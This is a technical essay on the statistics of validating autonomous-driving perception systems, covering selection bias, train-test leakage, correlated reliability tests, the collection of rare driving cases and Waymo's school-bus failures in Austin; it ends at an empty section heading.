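Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the harm that selection does to an average. Take a population of N members, of which a dataset records a share f. Let σ be the standard deviation, across the population, of the quantity that the average describes, and let ρ be the correlation between that quantity and being recorded (1 for members in the dataset, 0 for the rest). Then

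error of the sample average = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

The formula needs no assumption about how the data arose, because it follows from writing the error as the covariance between the quantity and whether it was recorded, divided by f. In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, which is so small that the size of the population hardly matters. When what gets recorded depends on people's choices or on circumstances, ρ need not be that small.

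Equating the squared error with that of a simple random sample gives another effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) · ρ²)

Meng applied this formula to polls before the 2016 American presidential election. A large online survey implied a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. Meng guessed that all the polls together had reached up to 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. At that ρ, an estimate from their combined answers would be about as accurate as one from 400 randomly sampled voters.

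Response rates make the result easier to understand. If 1.05 per cent of other voters answer and only 0.95 per cent of Trump voters do, Trump gets 47.5 per cent of the answers in a tied race. That error of 2.5 percentage points is typical of a random sample of 400. But the usual formula for 2.3 million answers would give a margin of error of less than 0.07 points, so the pollster would be almost certain of a wrong figure. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way a larger biased dataset makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

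The figure of 400 depends on a rough guess about the polls and on the choice of population. Meng obtains 1,156 with the same gap in response rates but counting only the 137 million people who voted. The loss exceeds 99.9 per cent in both cases.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for the 2024 election with a survey of 60,000 people. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on attributes such as gender and race, but ρ for Trump support was still −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people but were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22. Texas, with 4,222 respondents, was equivalent to a random sample of 19, and Wyoming, with 88, to one of 17. These state figures include respondents who did not vote, so part of the error comes from turnout rather than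 Trump voters' reluctance to answer. The study still shows that matching a sample on visible attributes can leave most of the bias in place.

A dataset of driving clips can have both correlated frames and selection bias. The formula for clips accounts only for the correlation, while Meng's effective sample size accounts for selection bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) draws a similar contrast with the usual effective sample size, introduced by the statistician Leslie Kish, which accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but not for selection bias.

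#### Selection bias in a failure rate

Meng's formula implies a simple limit on how accurately a biased sample can measure rare failure rates. Suppose a detector fails in one situation in a million, and a fleet records 1 per cent of ordinary situations but only 0.5 per cent of those that cause failures, perhaps because crews stay in during storms. The measured failure rate will be half the true one. The correlation behind this error is about −0.00005, a hundredth of the correlation in the polls. The dataset estimates the failure rate about as accurately as 4 million randomly sampled situations would, and a tester would expect to see four failures among those.

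If a dataset understates the failure rate by a fraction b, it estimates that rate no more accurately than a random sample with 1/b² expected failures, however large the dataset is. For an understatement of 10 per cent, the limit is 100 expected failures. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) draws the same conclusion from Meng's work for machine learning in general, that more data cannot compensate for biased sampling.

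Recording a whole population removes the error. A company that logs every mile its fleet drives has f = 1 and no selection bias for those miles. But that population doesn't include next year's miles in new cities. To cover those as well, the formula has to be applied to the larger population of past and future driving, where f is less than 1.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the framework ignores errors other than sampling bias and does not judge whether data suit a different purpose, such as following a trend. The dispute concerned large surveys that had overestimated how many Americans were vaccinated against COVID-19. The reply estimates that for deciding where to send resources, one such survey was still worth thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The objection also applies to driving data. If a fleet always records half of its failures, the bias cancels in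 the ratio between two software versions, so the data can still show whether the new version fails less often than the old one, but not whether either is safe enough.

### Leakage between training and test data

Correlation causes a further problem when related records end up in both the training and test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes leakage as information that reaches a model in training but would not normally be available in use, and notes that it usually inflates measured performance. If a developer shuffles video frames and sets aside every fifth one for testing, nearly every test frame will have a training frame recorded a fraction of a second before or after it. A model that memorised the training frames would therefore score well on the test.

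nuScenes and Argoverse 2 avoided this by keeping each drive whole, but different drives went down the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* measured the overlap for online mapping, in which a network uses the car's sensor data to draw the lane markings, road edges and crossings around it. In nuScenes, about 80 per cent of validation frames and 85 per cent of test frames were within 5 metres of a training frame. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45 and 42 per cent. *StreamMapNet* (2023) compared areas instead of frames and found that 85 per cent of the validation area in nuScenes and 54 per cent in Argoverse 2 also appeared in training.

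A network can exploit this by learning to recognise a building or a traffic sign and recalling the map that went with it. To prevent that, the researchers split the data by location. One split used separate streets in the same cities for training and testing, and another used different cities. On the new splits, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 100. Some conclusions about which design choices help also changed, so leakage had misled engineers about how to build the networks as well as how well they performed.

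The right way to split depends on the claim that the test should support:

- Splitting by drive removes neighbouring frames and is often enough for pedestrians and cars, which are rarely in the same place on another day.
- Splitting by street tests whether the model works in parts of a known city that it has not seen.
- Splitting by city tests whether it will work after an expansion. Results then depend heavily on which cities the developer holds back, so the researchers recommend averaging over several choices.

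Splitting training and test data by city may underestimate the performance of a robotaxi that will spend years on the streets where it trained, because it will benefit from recognising familiar junctions. But a score on familiar streets is misleading if the developer presents it as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Separating the training and test sets does not make the frames within the test set independent of each other, a problem that *Localization Is All You Evaluate* leaves to later research. Even with no leakage, a test set of 6,000 frames from 150 drives may, for some purposes, provide only as much information as a few hundred independent frames.

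### Reliability claims from correlated tests

A tester who has seen no failures cannot measure how strongly failures cluster, so the formula for effective sample size is of little use to them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore asked how much doubt about independence should, by itself, lower an assessor's confidence.

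Engineers have good reasons to doubt that failures are independent. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that encounters one may keep encountering others for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. Conditions can steadily worsen too, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknown numbers. One is p, the probability that the system fails a random test, and the other is λ, the probability that it fails again immediately after a failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, both failures and successes come in runs. The probability of passing n tests in a row is

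(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small p, this is approximately e^(−n(1−λ)p), so the zero-failure bound of 3/p tests becomes 3/((1 − λ)p). If failures come in runs of ten on average (λ = 0.9), the tester needs ten times as many tests without a failure. If λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing them all, however many are run.

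An extension of conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor also state how probable it is that the tests are positively correlated. If the assessor puts that probability at 5 per cent, their confidence at first closely follows the independent case as tests without failures accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because even a system with a small failure probability should eventually fail in a long enough series of independent tests. If it doesn't, the remaining explanation is that the tests could not reveal failures, because they were all easy or because the software that checks the results was broken.

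A small doubt about whether tests are independent can make their results useless for a safety claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a system that passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a 0.35 per cent doubt about independence, Salako and Zhao report a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

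Suppose the assessor began with 70 per cent confidence that the system met a goal of one failure in 100,000 tests. By their formula, a 0.2 per cent doubt about independence raises the bound only to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, but useful bounds abruptly disappear at about 0.26 per cent. Tests without failures do not reduce the probability that the tests are perfectly correlated, so the assessor cannot reach 99 per cent confidence if that probability is too large.

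Several things limit the damage:

- Doubt about negative correlation, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, has practically no effect on a clean record.
- If the system might be entirely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. With 70 per cent initial confidence in perfection and a 5 per cent doubt, it levels off at about 93 per cent. This is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for a car that relies on machine learning.
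- A few failures can help in the long run. A system that fails once and then passes thousands of tests cannot have perfectly correlated results, so confidence can grow towards certainty again. It takes many more tests to get there, and more still if the failures came one after another.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) found the same pattern for the monitor that checks a car's planned movements. Their model lets the probabilities of a needless intervention and a missed danger depend on what the monitor did last. The independent model gave the most optimistic answer, and any doubt about independence made confidence in a failure rate below one in 100 rise and then fall to zero. They explain that lasting conditions can produce long easy stretches in which even a poor monitor makes no mistakes. The independent model stayed close to the others for longer when the assessor had strong prior evidence for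 both independence and the monitor's accuracy.

All these figures are worst cases, not forecasts that more testing will make a car less trustworthy. They show that repeating the same kind of test cannot rule out a flaw in the test itself. The models are also simple. In the two-number version, each result depends only on the one before, and the strength of that dependence never changes, so the model cannot represent a route that is dangerous every winter.

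### When an i.i.d. model is a reasonable approximation

An i.i.d. model can be wrong in ways that hardly affect the answer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) accepts that software updates and changing environments can violate the assumptions of independent miles and a constant failure rate, but argues that models based on them can still be useful approximations. It advises choosing a unit, such as a trip, a mission or a scenario, for which the i.i.d. assumption can be justified. For the pedestrian detector, the unit could be a whole encounter, which counts as a failure if the detector misses the person for long enough to matter. A million frames might then become a few thousand encounters, and the margin of error would be based on that smaller number.

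Salako and Zhao describe independence as a natural assumption when demands on the system are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between demands. A reactor shutdown system nearly meets these conditions, but a perception system that runs continuously does not. Data from separate trips on different days in different places are still closer to independent than consecutive frames are.

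Developers can check part of the assumption from their data. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the variance in the number of failures per drive should be about equal to the average, for drives of equal length. If the variance is five times the average, the data are roughly as informative as an independent sample a fifth the size. Developers can also recompute the result many times on randomly chosen whole drives instead of frames, and then on whole days or cities. If the margin of error grows at each step, the smaller units were not independent. Comparing early months with late ones can reveal drift, and planting known failures in the test can show whether the checking software detects them. If no failures were recorded, an assessor can repeat the calculation with a small doubt about independence and see whether the claim still holds.

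Selection bias is harder to check, because a dataset contains no information about what was not recorded. Meng points out that ρ cannot in general be estimated from the sample alone. Estimating it requires outside information, such as traffic counts that show how much driving happens at night. Chooi corrected the 2024 survey with the correlations from 2016 and reduced the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 to 5 percentage points. This worked because the bias was similar in both elections. A car developer could likewise compare the rate estimated before one release with the rate later seen in service and use the difference to correct the next estimate, provided the data were collected the same way.

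A small random sample can also be used to check a large biased one. A fleet could save a few seconds of video at moments chosen by a random number generator, whatever the car was doing. Ten thousand of these clips would be far too few to measure a rare failure rate, but enough to estimate the share of the fleet's driving done in rain to within about half a percentage point. That would show whether the main dataset contains only half as much rain as it should.

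## Finding and collecting data from the tail

Random samples contain few of the situations in which a pedestrian detector is likely to cause a death. Developers therefore also use tail-focused collection, which means gathering or generating rare or high-risk inputs more often than they occur in use. They decide which rare cases matter, check which of these the existing data lack, search recordings for the missing ones, and stage or synthesise any they cannot find. They then label the results, keep some only for testing, and continue collecting after release.

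### Deciding which rare cases matter

In the safety standard ISO 21448, as Abrecht and colleagues explain it, a triggering condition in the environment activates a weakness in a component, the component produces a wrong output, and that output may make the car behave dangerously. Engineers can work backwards from a hazard to the conditions that might trigger it. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, for example, the wrong output is a missing bounding box around the person, and the triggering condition might be low sun or a pushchair that hides the legs.

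The team can then rank the cases by multiplying how often each arises, how likely the detector is to fail in it and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears dark clothes in heavy rain, and the detector misses one in 1,000 of them. One pedestrian in 100,000 is a child running out from behind a bus, and the detector misses one in 20. If missing a child does ten times as much harm, the children account for five times as much risk as the people in dark clothes, although they are a hundred times rarer. Nobody knows the miss rates before testing, so the first ranking is a guess that the team has to revise.

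The ranking includes only the cases that somebody thought of. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the operational design domain. ISO 21448 lists scenario factors as a starting point, but Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard gives no concrete method for finding missing conditions. Such lists are most likely to miss unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, one scene that Adee and colleagues examined showed cars loaded on a trailer. A laser-scanner network that has learned to associate cars with the road surface may not handle this scene, even though a list that includes both "car" and "trailer" appears to cover it.

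ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to Abrecht and colleagues, its clause 11 requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds requirements for the data. It treats a dataset as a product with its own lifecycle, in which developers derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements, check the data against those requirements and maintain the data afterwards.

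### Measuring what the data cover

Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, measures how many of the possible combinations of values for any t attributes appear in a dataset. Its users expect most failures to require only a few conditions at once, and therefore expect a small t to catch them. The earlier example of twenty attributes with four levels each has 3,040 combinations for pairs (t = 2) and 72,960 for triples (t = 3).

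Each scene has twenty attributes, so it counts towards 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A developer who can choose the scenes therefore needs far fewer of them than one who waits for them to occur. The table gives the number of scenes needed to leave, on average, fewer than one combination missing. In the simulated scenes, every level is equally likely. In the random driving data, as before, each attribute has an 85 per cent chance of taking its usual level and a 5 per cent chance of taking each unusual one. Both calculations assume that the attributes vary independently.

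| Attributes combined (t) | Combinations | Simulated scenes needed | Random driving scenes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | about 125 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | 72,960 | about 710 | about 83,000 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | about 3,600 | about 2.1 million |

Even a test set that covers every combination of three conditions can miss a failure that needs four. The measure also counts a combination as covered after a single example, and it leaves out the timing of events and any attribute that nobody listed. It is good for finding gaps in a test plan, but full coverage is weak evidence that testing is finished.

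Engineers at the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed four measures for databases of scenarios extracted from real driving. The first, which de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, call tag-based coverage, compares the database with a description of the domain. Each scenario belongs to a category, such as a cut-in, and carries tags, such as the position of a nearby vehicle. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

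coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over all tags and categories. Coverage is 100 per cent when every tag appears at least n times in every category.

The other three measures check whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings:

- Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario.
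- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users, such as all those who came near the car, who take part in at least one scenario.
- Actor-over-time coverage is the share of the time these road users spend near the car during which they are part of a scenario. It exposes a database that includes a vehicle only when it is far away.

The TNO team applied the measures to HighD, a collection of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, each appeared at least ten times in every category, so tag-based coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10. But only about 75 per cent of the recorded moments belonged to any scenario. The rest had either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category.

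de Gelder and colleagues note that one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise time-based coverage to 100 per cent. (The ego vehicle is the car under study.) This makes the score complete without adding much knowledge, because a car swerving round a mattress on an empty road would then count as covered. The tags have a similar weakness. They include only the two types of vehicle in HighD, cars and trucks, so the lack of motorcycles does not lower the score. Tag-based coverage also pairs each tag with a category but never combines tags with each other.

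These limits follow partly from de Gelder and colleagues' decision to adopt earlier advice that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. Engineers can use such a measure to decide when to stop, but only in relation to a list that somebody has already written. The team leaves for future work whether the data and the list are complete, a question that estimates of missing mass partly address.

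### Searching recorded driving

A company with a large fleet has probably already recorded many of the rare events it needs, but they are scattered among millions of miles of uneventful driving. Cars cannot upload everything they record, so engineers install triggers, which are rules that save a clip when something specific happens, such as the car braking hard or a safety driver taking over. Triggers miss any event that doesn't match their rules. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame and the car passes a metre away without braking or a takeover, neither of these rules will save the clip.

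Shadow mode can catch some of these events. The software runs in a car without controlling it while a person drives, and saves a clip when its planned action differs from the driver's. If the driver swerves around a pedestrian the software has missed, the disagreement reveals the error. But most disagreements are harmless. If the driver and software differ over style every 100 miles, and the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, only about one saved clip in a thousand shows a dangerous mistake. Shadow mode also misses any hazard that both the driver and the software overlook, and it cannot show what would have happened if the software had been in control.

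#### Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles

The most detailed public figures on searching driving logs come from Waymo. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset of 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, for testing systems that turn camera images directly into a driving path. To find candidate segments, they wrote rules for situations such as cyclists losing control nearby, debris in the car's path and emergency vehicles blocking the road. They also used Google's Gemini model to search the database for specific unusual objects. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers accepted 30 per cent of those miles, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the original distance.

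This figure is better read as the yield of one search than as the frequency of long-tail scenarios in daily driving, which is how Xu and colleagues present it, because the case study gives the share of selected miles that reviewers rejected but not the share of discarded miles they would have accepted. If one in a thousand discarded miles also contained a long-tail event, the search missed about 6,400 such miles, three times as many as it found.

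A random audit could test, with little effort, whether the search missed most of the relevant miles. If reviewers watched about 9,300 randomly chosen miles from the discarded recordings and found nothing of interest, the zero-failure bound would show with 95 per cent confidence that the search had found at least half of the relevant miles. Reviewers would not need to know in advance what they were looking for, so the audit could also reveal kinds of event that nobody had written a rule for.

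The rules also miss cases because they depend on automatic labels from object detection, tracking and prediction. For example, a rule that selects pedestrians who behave unexpectedly cannot select a person the labelling software did not detect. The labelling software should miss fewer people than the car does, because it can use more computing power and look at later frames, but the people it does miss are likely to be hard for the car to detect too.

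#### Selection by a language model

By 2026, researchers were using general-purpose AI models for more of the search. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 100,000 30-second clips that engineers at the robotaxi company Motional had prefiltered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip's front-camera video from 1 for ordinary driving to 10 for extremely rare and dangerous events. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them as long-tail scenarios. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds.

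The high confirmation rate shows that the model raises few false alarms. As with Waymo's search, it does not show how many relevant clips scored below 5. Hazards that appear only in the side or rear cameras were unlikely to be selected.

The selection rule is also a problem for safety testing. Gemini could give a clip a high score only if something unusual clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This suits a dataset meant to teach good driving decisions because it excludes irrelevant odd objects, but it also excludes clips in which the car failed to react to something important. A car that drove past a stopped school bus without slowing down would get a low score, even though that clip would be especially useful to a safety engineer.

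Most of the selected clips are also fairly mild. 81.3 per cent scored 5 or 6, which requires a clear reaction but not a near-conflict, and only 0.4 per cent, about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. The researchers say these shares describe a curated benchmark, not how often the events occur naturally.

The meaning of "long-tail" can differ between datasets. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios, collected over two years and filtered for rare events such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. It also counts night driving as long-tail because 88 per cent of the scenarios took place in daylight, although night driving is not rare for a robotaxi. A developer who combines public long-tail datasets therefore needs to check what each one counts as rare.

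#### Surprising errors, similar scenes and incident reports

Adee and colleagues developed a search, at Bosch, for scenes that contradict what experts believe about the causes of failure. In their case study, the failures are objects that a laser-scanner network misses:

1. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which others. For example, they might propose that a network misses more objects when something partly hides them.
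2. The researchers estimate the probabilities in the diagram from training data.
3. For each object in new data, they calculate a p-value, the share of training examples whose outcomes were at least as improbable according to the diagram.
4. They flag a scene if it contains more improbable outcomes than the chosen significance level allows.
5. Experts examine the flagged scenes. If they suspect a new cause, such as dense traffic, they add it to the diagram and check whether fewer scenes are then surprising.

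This method can reveal a cause that no trigger was designed to find, but it requires labels that show which objects the network missed. Some flagged scenes contain labelling errors, and others are surprising only by chance. At a significance level of 5 per cent, a single improbable outcome among ten objects is enough to flag a scene. Because the method looks for errors that the listed causes fail to explain, it does not flag errors that a listed cause explains, even if there are a thousand of them and they are dangerous.

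Once engineers have one example of a failure, they can search for similar ones. A network converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the search returns the clips whose numbers are closest to the example's. The results depend on which differences the network preserves, so a search that starts from Koopman's construction worker with a portable stop sign may return hundreds of pedestrians standing beside fixed stop signs. Similarity search also tends to find more cases of the kinds already in the collection rather than new kinds.

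Crash reports, police citations and complaints come from people outside the company, so they can reveal failures that its own triggers missed. They cover events unevenly because someone has to notice an event and have a reason to report it, so a near miss on an empty street at night will usually go unreported.

### Staging and synthesising the rest

Some cases are too rare to find in logs or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers can stage them on a test track, with a dummy in place of a child, or generate them in simulation. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that choosing such data by risk can help. The system in the paper used a camera to detect other aircraft so that an automatic controller could climb or descend to avoid them.

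The method calculates how much an error by the camera system would increase the risk of collision in each situation s:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

Here ε is the error and ρ(s, ε) is the risk after making it, given how the controller and both aircraft will then behave. For this detector, an error means missing the other aircraft, so w(s) is the extra risk of a miss. w(s) is low when the aircraft are far apart and also when they are so close that they will collide whether or not the detector works. It is highest when detecting the other aircraft would leave just enough time to avoid a collision. The researchers generated more training images of situations with high w(s).

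They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which two aircraft would come within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically unless one of them took action. Training the detector on images chosen by risk led to 33 per cent fewer near-collisions than training it on images in which the other aircraft's position was spread evenly over the camera's view. Adding a risk term to the training loss helped much less. It reduced near-collisions only slightly on its own, and combining it with the images chosen by risk increased the reduction from 33 to 37 per cent.

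The 33 per cent is a comparison with evenly spread positions, so it does not measure the advantage over an i.i.d. sample of real flights. The method also needs a model of how errors lead to collisions. Corso and colleagues could build one because they needed only a few variables, such as relative altitude and time until the aircraft meet, to describe each encounter. Describing a city street would take many more variables. The researchers state that the method does not guarantee safety and that a system designed with it still needs separate validation.

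Synthetic images can differ from real ones in ways that people cannot see but that affect a network's output. For example, a detector may learn to recognise the clean edge around a computer-generated pedestrian and then do worse on real pedestrians in fog. Recording on real roads, as Abrecht and colleagues advise, avoids this problem.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) presents a system that generates multi-camera views of rare driving events. The researchers fine-tuned a driving model with real or synthesised recordings and compared the results on complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. This is the right kind of comparison, but they made it in a simulator. The model's actions affect what happens next there, but the images are also artificial. A test on real recordings of rare events would be more convincing, but developers can't run one for events they have never recorded,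 which are the events for which they most need synthetic data.

### Labelling the cases

Rare scenes are hard to label because there may be several acceptable ways to handle them. The recorded path shows what one driver did, which may not have been the best choice. For Waymo's dataset, labellers picked the moment when an event became visible and required a decision. Software then proposed up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and reduced them to a small, varied selection. Labellers chose three, at least one of which had to be acceptable, and scored each from 0 to 10. A driving model scores well if it stays close to a highly rated path.

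The scores do not fully reflect severity. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a violation of safety, law or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Read literally, these rules would give 8 points to a path whose only fault was a collision, although a collision would probably involve several violations. A model's own score cannot fall below 4, even if it turns right where all three rated paths turn left. The average over many scenes can therefore be fairly high even if the model fails badly in a few. Fine-tuning on the long-tail training data raised a baseline model's average from 7.14 to 7.22, which does not show whether it became less likely to crash. A safety team would also want the number of dangerous choices for each hazard.

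For nuReasoning, Gemini drafted explanations of each driving decision and human experts corrected them. Before correction, the experts agreed with about 85 per cent of the explanations and with 76 per cent of the assessments of alternative actions. Gemini's instructions were to treat the path the car took as correct. If a traffic light or another part of the scene seemed inconsistent with that path, it had to interpret the scene so that the path was reasonable. If a car had run a red light, Gemini might therefore have drafted an explanation of why it was right to proceed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias the explanations, and rely on the reviewers to remove unsupported ones.

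They also excluded cases that remained ambiguous after review. This makes the labels cleaner but the dataset easier, since a scene that two experts can't agree on is likely to be hard for a car too. A safety team could keep such scenes in a separate set and test only whether the car slows down or requests help.

### Test sets that are deliberately not i.i.d.

A developer who has collected several hundred rare cases can train on them, test on them, or split them between the two, as long as no case is used for both. The developer also has to keep the test cases out of the random sample used to measure average performance.

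Machine-learning researchers have traditionally preferred test data from the same distribution as the training data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that this habit discourages developers from looking for corner cases with severe consequences. They recommend learning from software engineers, who have long tested programs under stress as well as in average use. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences and found that evaluations concentrated on a few measures of predictive performance and neglected many properties that matter when people use a model.

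Abrecht and colleagues also say that i.i.d. sampling is not always suitable, for example when a tester wants to measure how one factor affects performance. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the pedestrian detector misses more wheelchair users at night than by day. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and a fifth of these encounters happen at night, a random sample would need about 10 million pedestrians to include 200 wheelchair users at night. Deliberately collecting 200 night cases and 200 day cases could be enough to detect a difference between miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent.

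A deliberately built test set can also separate the effects of factors that usually occur together. In ordinary recordings, night scenes may contain more rain, more empty streets and fewer children than day scenes, so a difference in miss rates could have several causes. A tester who records the same people on the same street by day and by night removes most of the other differences. This comparison measures how darkness affects the detector, but not how often the detector fails in use.

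Such sets lose value as developers learn from them. Once engineers have repaired every failure in a set, a perfect score shows that the known faults have not returned but is weak evidence about new cases of the same kind. Huang and colleagues keep 1,000 clips private partly for this reason, and Waymo reserves recordings from several cities in its dataset for testing. A company could likewise withhold part of each new batch until the final test before a release.

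For every case, the developer should record how it entered the collection:

- which recordings the search covered, and how many miles or hours they contained
- which trigger, search term or incident report selected the case, and with what threshold
- how many candidates the search produced and how many the reviewers rejected
- whether the case is real, staged or synthetic, and which other cases come from the same drive
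- which software version was driving, and whether a person intervened

Without a record of how cases were selected, nobody can later work out how much more likely the collection was to include a wheelchair user at night than an ordinary pedestrian, so nobody can reweight the results to match real frequencies.

### Monitoring after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448, as Abrecht and colleagues summarise it, requires developers to monitor the system in operation, to check whether their estimate of the residual risk was correct and to identify new risks as the surroundings change. Monitoring also supplies new cases for the collection. It has the same weakness as triggers, because a company can act only on failures that appear in its logs or that somebody reports.

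#### School buses in Austin

Monitoring and deliberate data collection can both work as planned and still leave a problem unsolved. In March 2026, *Wired* reported one such case, in which a school district tried to help Waymo. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its red signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive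 on.

Waymo's monitoring found the first such event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The failure came from an interaction between two parts of the software, one of which had just changed. A list of rare objects would not have prevented it, because school buses are common and the cars had stopped for them. Replaying a fixed set of school-bus encounters in simulation before each release might have revealed the problem, if the simulated car could start moving again after stopping.

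The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had its own data from cameras it fitted to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo announced on 5 November that it had updated the software, though some of those cars may not have received the update yet.

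According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, the district offered to help Waymo in early December. It provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district's transport director said that the cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January the total number of violations had reached 24.

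The later failures may have had little to do with how buses look. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car had stopped correctly and sent the right query, so more pictures of buses would have helped only if they had made its software confident enough not to send one.

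The data from the December session may still have been useful despite the violations that followed, because new recordings take time to reach the software in the cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its performance had improved materially since the software update. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports the company's claim that it had received no school-bus citation since March. Neither the company nor the district has published how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. That number is needed to calculate a failure rate or to compare the cars with human drivers, whom the district's cameras catch about 7,000 times a year.

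NHTSA is not yet satisfied that the correction worked. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and NHTSA will try to determine what caused them.

#### Restricting operation while the cause is unknown

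Restricting where or when the cars drive reduces exposure immediately, whereas new data reduce risk only after engineers have understood a failure, changed the software and tested the change. Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating in the early morning and the afternoon, when children use school buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

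Waymo did restrict its service in response to two other failures in 2026. After finding that its cars might slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). All affected cars had the interim update by 20 April. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. It again limited the cars' operation before it had a permanent remedy, according to a second notice from NHTSA (2026).

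## Estimating real-world failure rates from tail-focused samples

A test set full of rare cases can show how well a system handles them, but the system's average failure rate on that set doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. If a quarter of the pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs, the detector's average miss rate depends mostly on how the set was put together. To estimate the real-world failure rate, testers weight the failure rate for each kind of situation by how common that situation is on the road.

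### Stratified sampling

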